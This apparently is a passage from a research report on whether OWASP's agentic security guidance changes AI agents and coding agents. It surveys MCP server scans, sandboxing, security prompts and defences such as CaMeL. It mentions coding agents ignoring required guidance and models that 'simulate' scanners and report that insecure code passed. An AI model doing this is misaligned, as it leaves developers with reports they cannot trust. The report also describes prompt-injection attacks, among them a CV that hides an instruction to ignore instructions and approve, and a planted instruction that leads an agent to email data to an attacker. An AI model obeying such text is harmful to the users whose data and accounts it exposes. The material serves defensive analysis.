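Two studies from the summer of 2026 give very different figures for how many of these servers lack basic protection. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the entire public registry of 21,643 servers in August and scanned the source code of 14,353. The scanner flagged 9.57 per cent as open to the network without checking who was calling. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) looked for servers on the public internet in July and tested 414 of them while they were running. Of these, 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, a common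 standard for controlling who may use a service.

One likely reason for the difference is that the registry includes servers that run on the user's own computer and don't need to accept connections from strangers, while Padilla examined only servers that strangers could reach. Padilla's 91.8 per cent is also not the share of servers that are insecure, because a server can require a secret key instead of using OAuth, and one that provides weather forecasts may need no access control at all.

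The counts of actual vulnerabilities are lower. Padilla found 68 worth reporting, including SQL injection, so at most 16 per cent of the tested servers had a reportable vulnerability. Kraishan's scanner reported high-severity problems in 11.14 per cent of servers. After checking 414 findings by hand, Kraishan lowered the estimate to about 7.6 per cent, or almost 1,100 servers, to allow for false alarms. The estimate excludes problems the scanner missed, so the true share may be higher.

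Hasan and colleagues published a study of 1,899 open-source servers in 2025, before the agentic list came out. As summarised in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), it found general vulnerabilities in 7.2 per cent of the servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent. In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains instructions meant to mislead the model. The similarity between 7.2 per cent and the newer figure of 7.6 per cent doesn't show that the list changed nothing, because the two teams scanned different sets of servers for different problems and the match could easily be a coincidence.

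Servers also change after someone has checked them. Among servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51.1 per cent had changed what they offered and 40.6 per cent had done so silently. Another 4.2 per cent kept their name in the registry but sent users to a different host, and the protocol doesn't reveal this change to people who have already installed the server. A developer who completes a checklist before connecting an agent to a server checks only the version available that day. To stay protected, the developer would have to pin that version or repeat the check automatically.

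Of the servers Padilla had confirmed, 41.6 per cent disappeared within three days, between two rounds of measurement. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. Some may do so, but the missing servers could also have been experiments or have moved to a new address.

### OpenClaw and similar agents

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer and can work with their files, email and calendar. Users can add "skills" written by other people. It came out in November 2025, and by the following May it was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, with more than 360,000 stars. It also had over 100 public vulnerability records, five of them critical. Part of that number may be due to its popularity, because more people look for and report flaws in widely used software.

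*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenClaw with three similar agents. IronClaw's developers made security a main goal, and Nanobot's tried to keep the code small. NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment. The researchers chose the most popular agent of each of four kinds, so the results describe a range of designs and can't be used to estimate percentages for all agents.

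Only NemoClaw sandboxed the whole agent. The other three had partial sandboxing, meaning it covered only some of the ways to attack the agent or the user had to configure it. Reviewers who recorded only whether a sandbox existed would probably have given all four the same label. Some of the 70 per cent of projects with sandboxing in the larger study may therefore have protection that is incomplete or switched off.

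None of the four agents kept the work of one tool separate from that of the next. On an ordinary computer, the operating system prevents one program from reading another's memory. In these agents, text that one tool fetched from a website stayed in what the model read when choosing its next action. Pirch and colleagues think developers could reduce this danger by giving each tool only the information it needs, but they saw no deliberate attempt to do so.

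They concluded that running these agents safely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. Most users of a personal assistant have neither the knowledge nor the patience to do this. The web frameworks that left protection against cross-site request forgery off by default had a similar weakness, but they relied on programmers, rather than ordinary users, to turn it on.

### Why the inspections can't credit the lists

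Approval steps, sandboxes and permission rules all fit OWASP's principle of least agency, but the Index can't show that the agentic list led companies to adopt them, mainly because Staufer and colleagues closed it on 31 December 2025, three weeks after the list came out. Companies could hardly have read the list, changed their products and published the changes in that time. The Index can serve as a baseline for later comparisons.

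This edition also can't easily be compared with the 2024 one. The researchers changed most of the questions, kept only nine fields unchanged, and covered fewer products in more depth. A future edition would be easier to compare with this one if it repeated the eight safety fields exactly.

Dai and colleagues inspected the projects five months after the agentic list appeared, long enough for some developers to have acted on it. But they inspected each project only once, so their data don't distinguish a sandbox added in April 2026 from one added in 2024. GitHub normally keeps earlier versions, so someone could apply the same labels to the code as it stood in November 2025. Doyle and Walden used old copies of web applications in much the same way.

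Even a clear rise in safeguards after December 2025 could have several causes. Customers were asking more questions about agents, and the problems with OpenClaw's skills had made news. OWASP had also warned about excessive agency in its earlier list for language models and had published guidance on threats to agents since February 2025. Developers who followed that advice would already have had the safeguards when the new list came out.

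Another difficulty is that Dai and colleagues defined their categories of safeguards using research and OWASP's list for language models. The safeguards they counted would therefore bear some resemblance to OWASP's advice even if no developer in the sample had ever read an OWASP document.

### Signs that people use the agentic list

Evidence of interest in OWASP's agentic list is easier to find than evidence that developers apply it. In a March press release, OWASP (2026) wrote of "rapid industry uptake" of several documents, including the agentic list, but gave no number of users. Its download figure is for its 2026 list for language models, not the agentic list. Its community grew from more than 25,000 members in March to more than 30,000 on LinkedIn by September, but joining a LinkedIn group doesn't show that a developer has changed any software.

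OWASP launched an Agentic Adoption Challenge along with the list. According to *Agentic Security*, a set of slides from January (Sotiropoulos, 2026), the challenge invited organisations to put the list into practice and offered them support, recognition, certification and a chance to present their work at RSAC, a large security conference. The March press release announced a workshop there with organisations that were implementing the list. Neither document names these organisations or describes what they changed. The programme could still produce good evidence if participants published their agents' safeguards from before and after joining, and if OWASP reported on participants that dropped out.

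OWASP's survey of 53 projects mostly concerns the growth of agents, and the published accounts of it give no figure for how many projects used the agentic list. VPNCentral reports that the survey used GitHub data from April 2026 on releases, popularity and security advisories. Seven of the projects released new versions at least daily, which would make any manual checklist hard to keep up with.

People who study and certify agents have begun to use the list as a common vocabulary. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns at least one of the list's ten codes to each of 451 incident records within its scope. It assigns a code only where a source supports the match, and it warns that the codes are a search aid, not an estimate of risk. OWASP has matched the list's entries to the requirements of AIUC-1, the certification standard tied to insurance. The registry could improve later editions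 of the list, and the matching could help an auditor decide what to test, but neither is evidence that a developer has added a safeguard to an agent.

Security companies are among the most visible users. Fujitsu, a sponsor of the OWASP project, said in the March release that it used OWASP's frameworks to develop tools for scanning agents. The list would affect agents indirectly if developers fixed flaws those tools found, but a sponsor's statement in a press release is weak evidence that this has happened.

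### A toolkit built around the ten risks

*Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes free software that Microsoft released in April, less than four months after the agentic list. Microsoft matched the toolkit's features to all ten entries on the list. The central component checks each action against a set of rules before the agent carries it out. The toolkit addresses tool misuse with a sandbox, misplaced human trust with an approval process that can require several people, and rogue agents with an emergency stop. Another component collects evidence on how an agent handles each of the ten risks, and it would be unlikely to exist in this form without the list.

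The list's influence on the rest is harder to judge. Microsoft wrote that the match was "by design", but also that the main ideas came from operating systems and other established technology. A company that wanted to control agents would probably have built a sandbox and an emergency stop without the list. Microsoft staff had also reviewed the list before publication, so the company may have influenced it too.

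The match between features and risks doesn't show how well the features work. For example, Microsoft's toolkit addresses goal hijacking with a component that classifies what an agent is trying to do. Only tests against realistic attacks would show whether it reliably detects a hijacked agent. The announcement mentions more than 9,500 software tests but doesn't give the rate at which the toolkit stops any of the ten kinds of attack.

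The toolkit also doesn't protect an agent until a developer installs and configures it. Microsoft made the checks part of the agent's normal operation because, in its words, optional security "tends to go unadopted". But this solves the problem only for developers who install the toolkit, which is itself optional. Microsoft has made that step easier by connecting the toolkit to popular frameworks for building agents, including LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK. A framework that turned the checks on by default in every new project would help much more.

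### What would count as application

At the launch of the agentic list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues gave one example of OWASP's advice being applied in a working system. They wrote that the internet company GoDaddy had implemented OWASP's proposal for an Agentic Naming Service and was using it in production. This account comes from OWASP, and the proposal was separate from the new list. The proposal also described a particular service that engineers could build, while the list's "Rogue agents" entry is a much vaguer starting point. The other examples in the post, such as references to OWASP's earlier guidance in publications by Microsoft and Nvidia, show only that people had read the guidance.

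The most direct evidence that the agentic list changes agents would be a developer's record of making a change because of it. Programmers usually write a short note when they alter a project's code, and many projects publish a summary of changes with each release. A note such as "require approval before sending email, to address ASI02" would connect an entry on the list to a safeguard in a particular agent. Researchers could search public projects for such notes, then check whether each safeguard works and is still there a few months later.

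A checklist code in a developer's notes does not by itself show that the checklist prompted a change. A security advisory may carry the code only because someone classified the flaw after finding it, and a developer may cite the checklist to justify a change that a customer had already demanded. A search for these codes would also miss some real influence, because many developers don't explain their reasons. If the code appears only in a file of instructions for a coding agent, it shows what the developer asked for, but someone would still have to check what the agent wrote.

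## Giving the checklist to the AI that writes the code

Coding agents now write a large share of new software, probably including much of the code in other AI agents. They read a request, edit a project's files, run its tests and propose the result. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. An agent wrote the first draft of 17 per cent of them in March 2026 and of more than 40 per cent by September.

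The reader of a security checklist is therefore often a model. This removes some of the obstacles that developers complained about, because a model can process 200 items in seconds and a developer has to supply the list only once.

### How guidance reaches a coding agent

A developer can put security guidance in the request itself, or ask a model to review the finished code against it. The third route is an instruction file in the project, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent loads at the start of every session. An invented example:

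```markdown
# AGENTS.md

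## Testing
- Run `npm test` before proposing a change.

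## Security
- Follow the OWASP Top 10.
- Pass values to SQL queries as parameters.
- If a redirect address comes from a request, check that its
  host is listed in `config/hosts.js` before redirecting.
```

The line about the Top 10 leaves the model to work out what applies. The line about redirects specifies when to act and what to check. (Without such a check, an attacker can send people a link to a trusted site that forwards them to a malicious one.)

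Few instruction files mention security. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories and found security instructions in 14.8 per cent of them and test procedures in 75.9 per cent. Another study, cited in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), found that about 4.4 per cent of the instructions in 12,110 rules files for the coding tool Cursor concerned security. The first figure is a share of files and the second a share of instructions, so they don't show a decline. Some teams may keep their security guidance in prompts or company-wide settings, which neither study would have covered.

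OpenSSF (2025), the foundation behind the Scorecard tool, published a guide to writing such instructions. Balter and Wheeler (2025), in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, explain that models were trained on a lot of insecure code, so developers who want secure code have to ask for it. The guide's sample text covers topics from database queries to container images, and includes an instruction to follow the OWASP Top 10 and, where applicable, OWASP's ASVS. OpenSSF warns against pasting the whole sample, because a model may then add unnecessary or incorrect code to stop attacks that can't happen.

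The foundation bases its recommendations on expert opinion and published research, and none of the experiments described here tested the guide as a whole. There is some support for its suggestion to ask the model to find and fix problems in its own answer. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 prompting techniques on three GPT models, in which repeated self-criticism reduced vulnerabilities by up to 68.7 per cent. The guide also suggests that the model "run or simulate" security scanners until the code passes. An agent that can run a real scanner should do so, because a model that only simulates the scan can easily report that insecure code passed.

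### A one-sentence reminder

Early experiments with reminders were discouraging. *BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on 392 tasks of writing the server side of a web application. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) reports that a general security reminder helped the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not the others. In *Broken by Default* (2026), which tested five older models such as GPT-4o, explicit security instructions lowered the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent.

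Work on existing projects was even harder. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents must write 186 features that human programmers had originally written with a vulnerability. The most successful agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 106 features, but only 22 of those were also secure, even though the prompt included a general reminder about security.

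The researchers then gave this agent a list of the weakness types in the benchmark and had it choose the relevant ones before starting. Secure, working solutions rose to 27, but working solutions overall fell to 93. When the researchers named the exact type of weakness, the agent produced 28 secure solutions and 103 working ones. The agent chose poorly from the list: it picked about seven types per task, and even in its secure solutions it had identified only two-thirds of the right ones.

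These scores are now out of date. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The tasks ranged from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of a project, and the instructions described only what the software should do. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded. Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that both worked and was secure on 25.1 per cent of tasks.

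The team repeated the experiment with four other models and added one sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working, no reminder | Working, reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
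| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the sentence raised the share of secure, working code by 16 to 22 percentage points with almost no loss of function. Each model attempted each task only once, but with 450 tasks, gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Similarly, in a code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, people found far more vulnerabilities when simply told to look for them.

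Most of the code was still insecure. The three models that improved reached about 50 per cent on memory errors and on the handling of file paths, but stayed near zero on information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold. A programmer can prevent many memory errors with a check next to the relevant code. But deciding which data a customer may see requires some knowledge of the business, which the task descriptions didn't include.

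The reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's score although it contained no information about how to write secure code, so Wu and colleagues' suggestion that models still lack this knowledge is doubtful as a general explanation. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge directly with 6,382 questions based on 456 rules from OWASP and CERT. Models scored far above chance, and their clearest weakness was explaining the reasons behind CERT's C and C++ rules. Those that knew more also tended to write more secure code, but they often failed to apply rules they knew.

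### The whole list or the relevant rule

Guo's team made the most direct comparison between a list and a reminder. They ran three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, on the same small open model, Qwen3.6. Each agent worked on 27 short Python tasks involving types of weakness that all three had failed to avoid before. The researchers varied the guidance in the prompt and counted how often an agent produced code that worked but failed the security tests.

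| Guidance | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 of OWASP's Secure Coding Practices | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP practices | 23.3% |
| The relevant practice, rewritten for this class of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions written for the specific task | 6.9% |

The full checklist, essentially the one the Estonian company gave its engineers, did about as well as a single sentence of guidance. Neither was clearly better than no guidance, nor were the relevant OWASP practices on their own. Only the two most specific kinds of guidance produced a clear improvement. An OWASP practice directly addressed the weakness in 19 of the 27 tasks, so missing items were not the main problem.

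The agents also didn't learn from their mistakes between sessions. When the researchers showed them a failed security test, the agents fixed the code 86 per cent of the time. In a new session, they made the same type of mistake in 26.7 per cent of attempts, about as often as agents that had never seen the failed test. They could have saved a note for later sessions, but none did so unprompted. When the researchers asked for a note, the rate fell to 15 per cent, mostly because the agents did better on close variants of the original task. Without such a note, an agent depends on what the developer gives it in each session.

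A rule about redirects shows what the rewriting adds. With the published version, an agent wrote code that would forward visitors to any address. When the rule was partly revised, an agent wrote a check that missed addresses such as `//evil.com`, which browsers treat as another website. The rule needed to state when it applied, what to check and which addresses to still allow.

Someone has to write these rules, and the researchers who rewrote them for this experiment knew which weakness each task contained. Guo and colleagues therefore built PRECEPT, a system that starts from published guidance and revises it whenever an agent fails a security test. They tested it on 129 new tasks. Without guidance, 37 to 42 per cent of attempts were both working and secure, depending on the agent. With the published guidance, the share was 41 to 43 per cent, not a significant gain. The revised guidance raised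 it to 48 to 51 per cent without making the code less likely to work.

The gain disappeared in real projects. On 48 SusVibes tasks, Codex wrote secure, working code in 6.9 per cent of attempts, with or without the revised guidance. Avoiding about half of the 30 failures the researchers examined would have required knowledge of the particular project. In ten of the 30, Codex never opened any of the guidance documents, although its instructions required it to. It usually took more than 100 steps per task, so even when it read a rule, it made most of its edits long afterwards.

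Long lists can work when their items are concrete. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on writing scripts that set up servers. The prompt included rules from the CIS benchmarks, a widely used set of recommended settings. Four models produced compliant scripts, and the best met 95 to 100 per cent of the rules, compared with 23 to 43 per cent for scripts by human developers. The other 12 could not follow so many constraints at once. The researchers graded the scripts against those rules, so the scores measure compliance with the list, not resistance to attack.

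A reminder therefore helps strong models a lot, but we don't know whether a full checklist would help them more. Wu and colleagues didn't test a checklist, and Guo's team tested only a small model, which even the reminder helped little. The evidence for specific rules is better, and it is consistent with the password experiments, in which many freelancers chose poor methods.

Developers can also turn some rules into automatic checks, so that compliance doesn't depend on the model following the prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, a tool that does this with instruction files. Agents complied with 88.3 per cent of the rules when the tool enforced them and 67 per cent when the rules were only in the prompt. These checks work much like compiler warnings. They require rules that a program can test, so they can't enforce an instruction like "follow the OWASP Top 10".

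### Side effects of asking for security

Andročec tested the effect of a paragraph of security requirements on complete web applications built by AI. The paragraph called for OWASP Top 10 practices and named specific measures, such as parameterised queries and password hashing with bcrypt or Argon2. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 applications with the paragraph and 100 without it. Scanners reported about a third fewer problems in the applications built with the paragraph, and 54 serious findings in those applications' own code, compared with 103 in the others.

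But the average number of outside packages per application roughly doubled, from about three to more than six, and serious warnings about known vulnerabilities in packages rose from 198 to 344. Many of these warnings came from the tools needed to install bcrypt and a few other packages, so they may have posed little danger to the running application. Twelve applications used only alternatives that didn't need these tools, and these applications had no serious package warnings. Naming a suitable package in the instructions might avoid the problem, although Andročec noticed this pattern only afterwards and didn't test it.

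The agents also built protections that the applications didn't need. Of the 38 applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 included a login or session package when the prompt contained the paragraph, compared with 17 when it didn't. OpenSSF warned about this kind of unnecessary code.

Andročec checked only that the applications started, not that they did what the user had asked. Many of the problems that disappeared were missing browser security settings, which are easy to add. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could have exploited these problems. The experiment also had no group that received only a plain reminder, so it can't show whether the specific measures mattered.

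Secure code can also be too strict to work. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 security requirements from his own manual and ran it on 28 BaxBench tasks.

| Guidance | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| The weaknesses that the tests check for | 27 | 23 | 85% |

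The manual produced only one more secure, working application than no guidance did. The secure share in the last column rose so much mainly because five fewer applications worked. Farinha found that some had failed because they were stricter than the tests expected. One, for example, required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`. He argues that the tests are at fault for relying on values the task never mentions. That is partly fair, but the same rule would stop a company's existing customers from logging in if they had short passwords.

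*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an ETH Zurich study in which instruction files tended to make agents less successful at their tasks and raised costs by more than 20 per cent. Those files covered all kinds of subjects, so the result is not specific to security, but it is a reason to keep the security checklist short.

### How maintainers treat agents' security changes

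A human reviewer may still catch what the agent missed. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents in popular GitHub projects, from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. They searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, read the 2,598 matches and confirmed that security was the main purpose of 1,293. These included new login features and stricter settings as well as fixes for vulnerabilities.

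Maintainers had decided on 1,130 of the agents' security changes and merged 61.5 per cent of them. They merged 77.3 per cent of the agents' other changes and 79.2 per cent of security changes by human authors in the same projects. The agents' security changes also received more comments, an average of 2.5 compared with 1.0, and more requests for revisions. Maintainers took a median of almost four hours to decide on them, compared with seven minutes for other changes.

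Most of the gap in merge rates between the agents' security changes and their other changes comes from size, which the researchers measured by the length of the description. Three-quarters of the security changes were in the largest of three size groups, where maintainers rejected more changes of every kind. If maintainers had merged security changes at the same rate as other changes of similar size, the overall rate would have been

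(125 × 84.6 + 153 × 84.1 + 852 × 60.2) / 1,130 ≈ 66 per cent

This leaves a gap of about 5 points instead of 16. The researchers did not adjust the comparison with human authors in the same way, so those figures don't show that maintainers distrust agents as such.

The extra care may also go to the wrong changes. Maintainers can tell from a change's title that it concerns security, but the vulnerabilities in SusVibes and Wu's benchmark arose in ordinary features whose descriptions never mentioned security. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that 58.2 per cent of agents' pull requests in popular projects received no explicit review. Codex wrote most of the pull requests behind the seven-minute median, and developers usually start Codex themselves, so they may have read the code before the pull request existed. That makes the median less alarming.

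### From benchmark scores to released products

Benchmark designers choose tasks in which programmers are likely to make a security mistake, and often tasks in which somebody has already made one. So a score of 25 per cent doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the code agents write is vulnerable or broken. The tests also cover only particular attacks, so code that passes may have other vulnerabilities.

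In most of these experiments the agent's first finished version was final, but a company may scan the code, have a second model review it and fix problems before release. A second model could help considerably, because models make different mistakes. For 44 per cent of the tasks, at least one of the six models Wu tested wrote secure, working code, while the best single model did so for only 25.1 per cent. A reviewer would still have to recognise which version was secure.

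Companies also change their software for years, while a benchmark usually ends after one task. An instruction file could become more useful over time if the team adds a rule after each mistake, or less useful if it gets so long that agents overlook much of it. Researchers could study this by comparing vulnerabilities in projects before and after they added security instructions, much as Nocera's team did for a scanner.

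The tests cover familiar flaws such as SQL injection and unsafe file paths. None of the experiments described here gave a model OWASP's agentic list, so they don't show whether a coding agent given that list would add an approval step to a refund agent, or require approval for every tool that can move money.

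## How far the record of ordinary software applies to AI agents

The pessimistic case about OWASP's agentic list is an argument from precedent:

1. Voluntary lists on their own changed ordinary software little or unevenly.
2. Developers of agents face the same incentives as other developers.
3. The risks of agents are similar in kind to the older ones.
4. Therefore the agent lists on their own will change agents little.

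This conclusion applies only to voluntary checklists on their own. It could still be true if agents became much safer for other reasons, such as banks requiring safeguards in their contracts or frameworks turning them on by default.

The older lists may have helped. The code review experiment could have missed a useful benefit, projects with a checklist at the Estonian company had fewer reported vulnerabilities, and nobody has compared programs that follow CERT C with similar programs that don't. Lists may also have influenced framework authors. But they clearly didn't make the flaws rare, since cross-site scripting and SQL injection still lead MITRE's ranking more than twenty years after the first OWASP Top 10. This record supports a forecast that the agentic list alone won't make its ten risks rare, but not a forecast that it will have no effect.

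### Pressure to ship and questions from buyers

Developers of ordinary software neglected guidance mainly because nobody asked for security and because they lacked time. Agent builders don't seem to have more time, and some popular projects release a new version every day. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the agentic list, reports in his slides that 70 per cent of senior executives put innovation ahead of security, although 84 per cent called security important, and that companies were securing only 24 per cent of their current generative AI projects. He has a reason to pick alarming figures, but industrial developers described similar priorities in 2020. He also reports that 55 per cent of employees use AI tools without the IT department's approval, which matters because a security department can't question the supplier of an agent it doesn't know about.

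Large buyers, however, took an interest early. JPMorgan, ABN AMRO and Airbus took part in the public consultation on the agentic list, according to the same slides. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, includes six of the list's ten risks in its AI Governance Framework. Tool misuse and privilege abuse aren't among the six, though the framework may cover them under other headings.

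Suppliers have responded to the OWASP list. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* matches nine of the ten risks, all except memory poisoning, to features of two Microsoft products. Copilot Studio is a tool for building agents, and Agent 365 lets a company's IT staff monitor, restrict and disable them. The paper is marketing, but Microsoft presumably expects customers to ask about these risks.

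Such questions go mostly to companies that sell to large organisations. A freelancer who builds a refund agent for a local shop will rarely get them. The premise about incentives is therefore stronger for small teams than for major suppliers.

### Why prompt injection has no parameterised query

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection because in both, an attacker gets a system to treat data as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous.

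A parameterised query keeps the database command separate from the visitor's text, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as a single sequence of text. The developer can add a sentence explaining that the email is only data, but that sentence is part of the same sequence, and the model may give more weight to what an attacker wrote in the email.

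In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions, or scan for attacks. These measures make an attack harder, but David C thinks developers may never be able to rule it out as they can with SQL injection. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can keep rewording the sentence.

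David C therefore recommends treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on their behalf. This leads to the same advice as OWASP's 2026 list, to limit the damage a fooled model can do. One simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If a stranger can't issue refunds, an agent that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

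SQL injection survived for decades although developers had a short, complete fix. OWASP has no such fix to recommend for prompt injection. This difference weakens the premise that the two risks are similar, but it makes the outlook for prompt injection worse. David C attributes the eventual decline of SQL injection to a decade of break-ins and the better defaults that followed, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection.

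Other agent risks are much closer to those of ordinary software. Security engineers already know what to do about an agent that has an administrator's password or an unverified component.

### Designs that keep hostile text away from decisions

Researchers have tried to build something like a parameterised query around the model. In the usual design, one model receives only the user's request and plans the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns answers that the system handles as data. Ordinary code then checks each action before the agent carries it out. The best-known such system is CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich.

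In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL and their own design on 15 freely available models, 13 of them small. The models did office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in a standard test environment. CapLite fixes the agent's actions before the agent reads anything untrusted, and refuses any recipient, amount or destination that the user did not state.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
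|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% |
| CapLite | 0% (of 13,935 attempts) | 28.1% |

Both designs stopped nearly every attack, but the agents completed fewer than half as many tasks as they did without a defence. Few companies would accept that loss by default. The loss may be much smaller with better models, because most of it in CapLite's case came from small models that planned badly. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that the loss from a related design tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

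They also found that an attack can pass from one agent to another even when CaMeL protects each of them. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and an attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks then succeeded 0.0 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent individually and 12.9 per cent without CaMeL.

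Another obstacle is that someone has to supply the rules that the code enforces, as *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out. Xu and colleagues tested three other defences in which the agent's own model writes the rules, and attacks got through on 11 to 14 of the 15 models. CapLite instead derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. It treats tools whose names begin with "get" or "search" as harmless reading and controls those whose names begin with "send" or "pay". A framework could do this automatically, so it is a more promising default than a policy that every developer has to write.

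*INFUSE* (2026) reported less favourable results for adaptations of CaMeL and another system, Progent. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut task completion by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which this was measured. The original systems might have done better than these adaptations. Developers may also prefer a weaker defence that lets agents complete more tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 7.5 per cent against a defence called PromptArmor, but agents completed 27.5 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 90 per cent with PromptArmor. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so the test probably had about 40 cases, and the difference in security may be only two successful attacks.

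### Models that resist by themselves

Improvements in the models are the best evidence against a gloomy forecast. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 tests of browser agents. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Every agent built on such a model benefits, even if its developer doesn't know about OWASP.

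No successes in 129 tests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent (3 / 129), assuming the tests are independent and typical. Attackers can also send far more than 15 messages, and results from one setting may not hold in another. VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had broken through 57.1 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

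Tests can also overstate how well a defence works if the attackers don't adapt to it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites work by Nasr's team in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. The newest models may have made prompt injection a much smaller problem in some products, but the tests don't show that a persistent attacker would fail.

### A few suppliers could change many agents

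Many agent developers rely on models from a few large companies and connect them to tools through the same protocol. If those suppliers turn on a protection, it can spread within months. Suppose frameworks used for 60 per cent of new agents switch on a sandbox, and one developer in five switches it off again. The sandbox then protects

0.60 × 0.80 = 48 per cent of new agents

In the earlier invented example of a published list, the guidance protected one project in eight.

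Copilot Studio has such defaults. Microsoft says that developers choose from predefined actions and connections, agents run in isolated environments, and an agent can't change its own logic unless someone republishes it. These limits apply even to developers who have never read the agentic list. Microsoft doesn't say how many attacks they stop.

Most web frameworks that included protection against cross-site request forgery left it off by default, which is a reason for caution. A supplier with thousands of customers also has to choose defaults that don't break its customers' agents, so the limits it sets may be loose. Shared components can spread a flaw as quickly as a fix. Sotiropoulos says the registries meant to let agents identify each other have "strong standards support" but "weak implementations".

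Still, this structure is the main reason agents could do better than the record of ordinary software suggests. The checklist might help a few suppliers decide what to build in.

### Sorting the ten risks

The argument from precedent leaves out differences between the list's entries that mattered for ordinary software. To separate the entries, we can ask whether a tool can check for each one, whether a framework can address it by default, and whether a known fix exists. The answers below and the forecasts based on them are this reference's inference. OWASP doesn't sort the risks this way, and nobody has tested the sorting.

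**Excess privileges (ASI03).** Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes a finance executive who asks an agent to check today's meetings. To do so, the agent gets access to the executive's whole account, including every email and document. In Sotiropoulos's example, a programming assistant holds a powerful key to a company's code on GitHub, and the key leaks to another agent during a handover. At an attacker's request, that second agent deletes a private project or makes it public.

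A tool can compare the permissions an agent has with those it uses. In an invented report:

```text
granted:          mail.read, mail.send, calendar.read,
                  calendar.write, files.read
used in 30 days:  calendar.read
```

Four of the five permissions are candidates for removal. The tool can't show that the agent will never need them, since one may be needed at the end of the year, but it gives a reviewer a short list. A framework can also start every agent with read-only access that expires after the task and require the developer to ask for more. The principle of giving each program only the access it needs is much older than language models.

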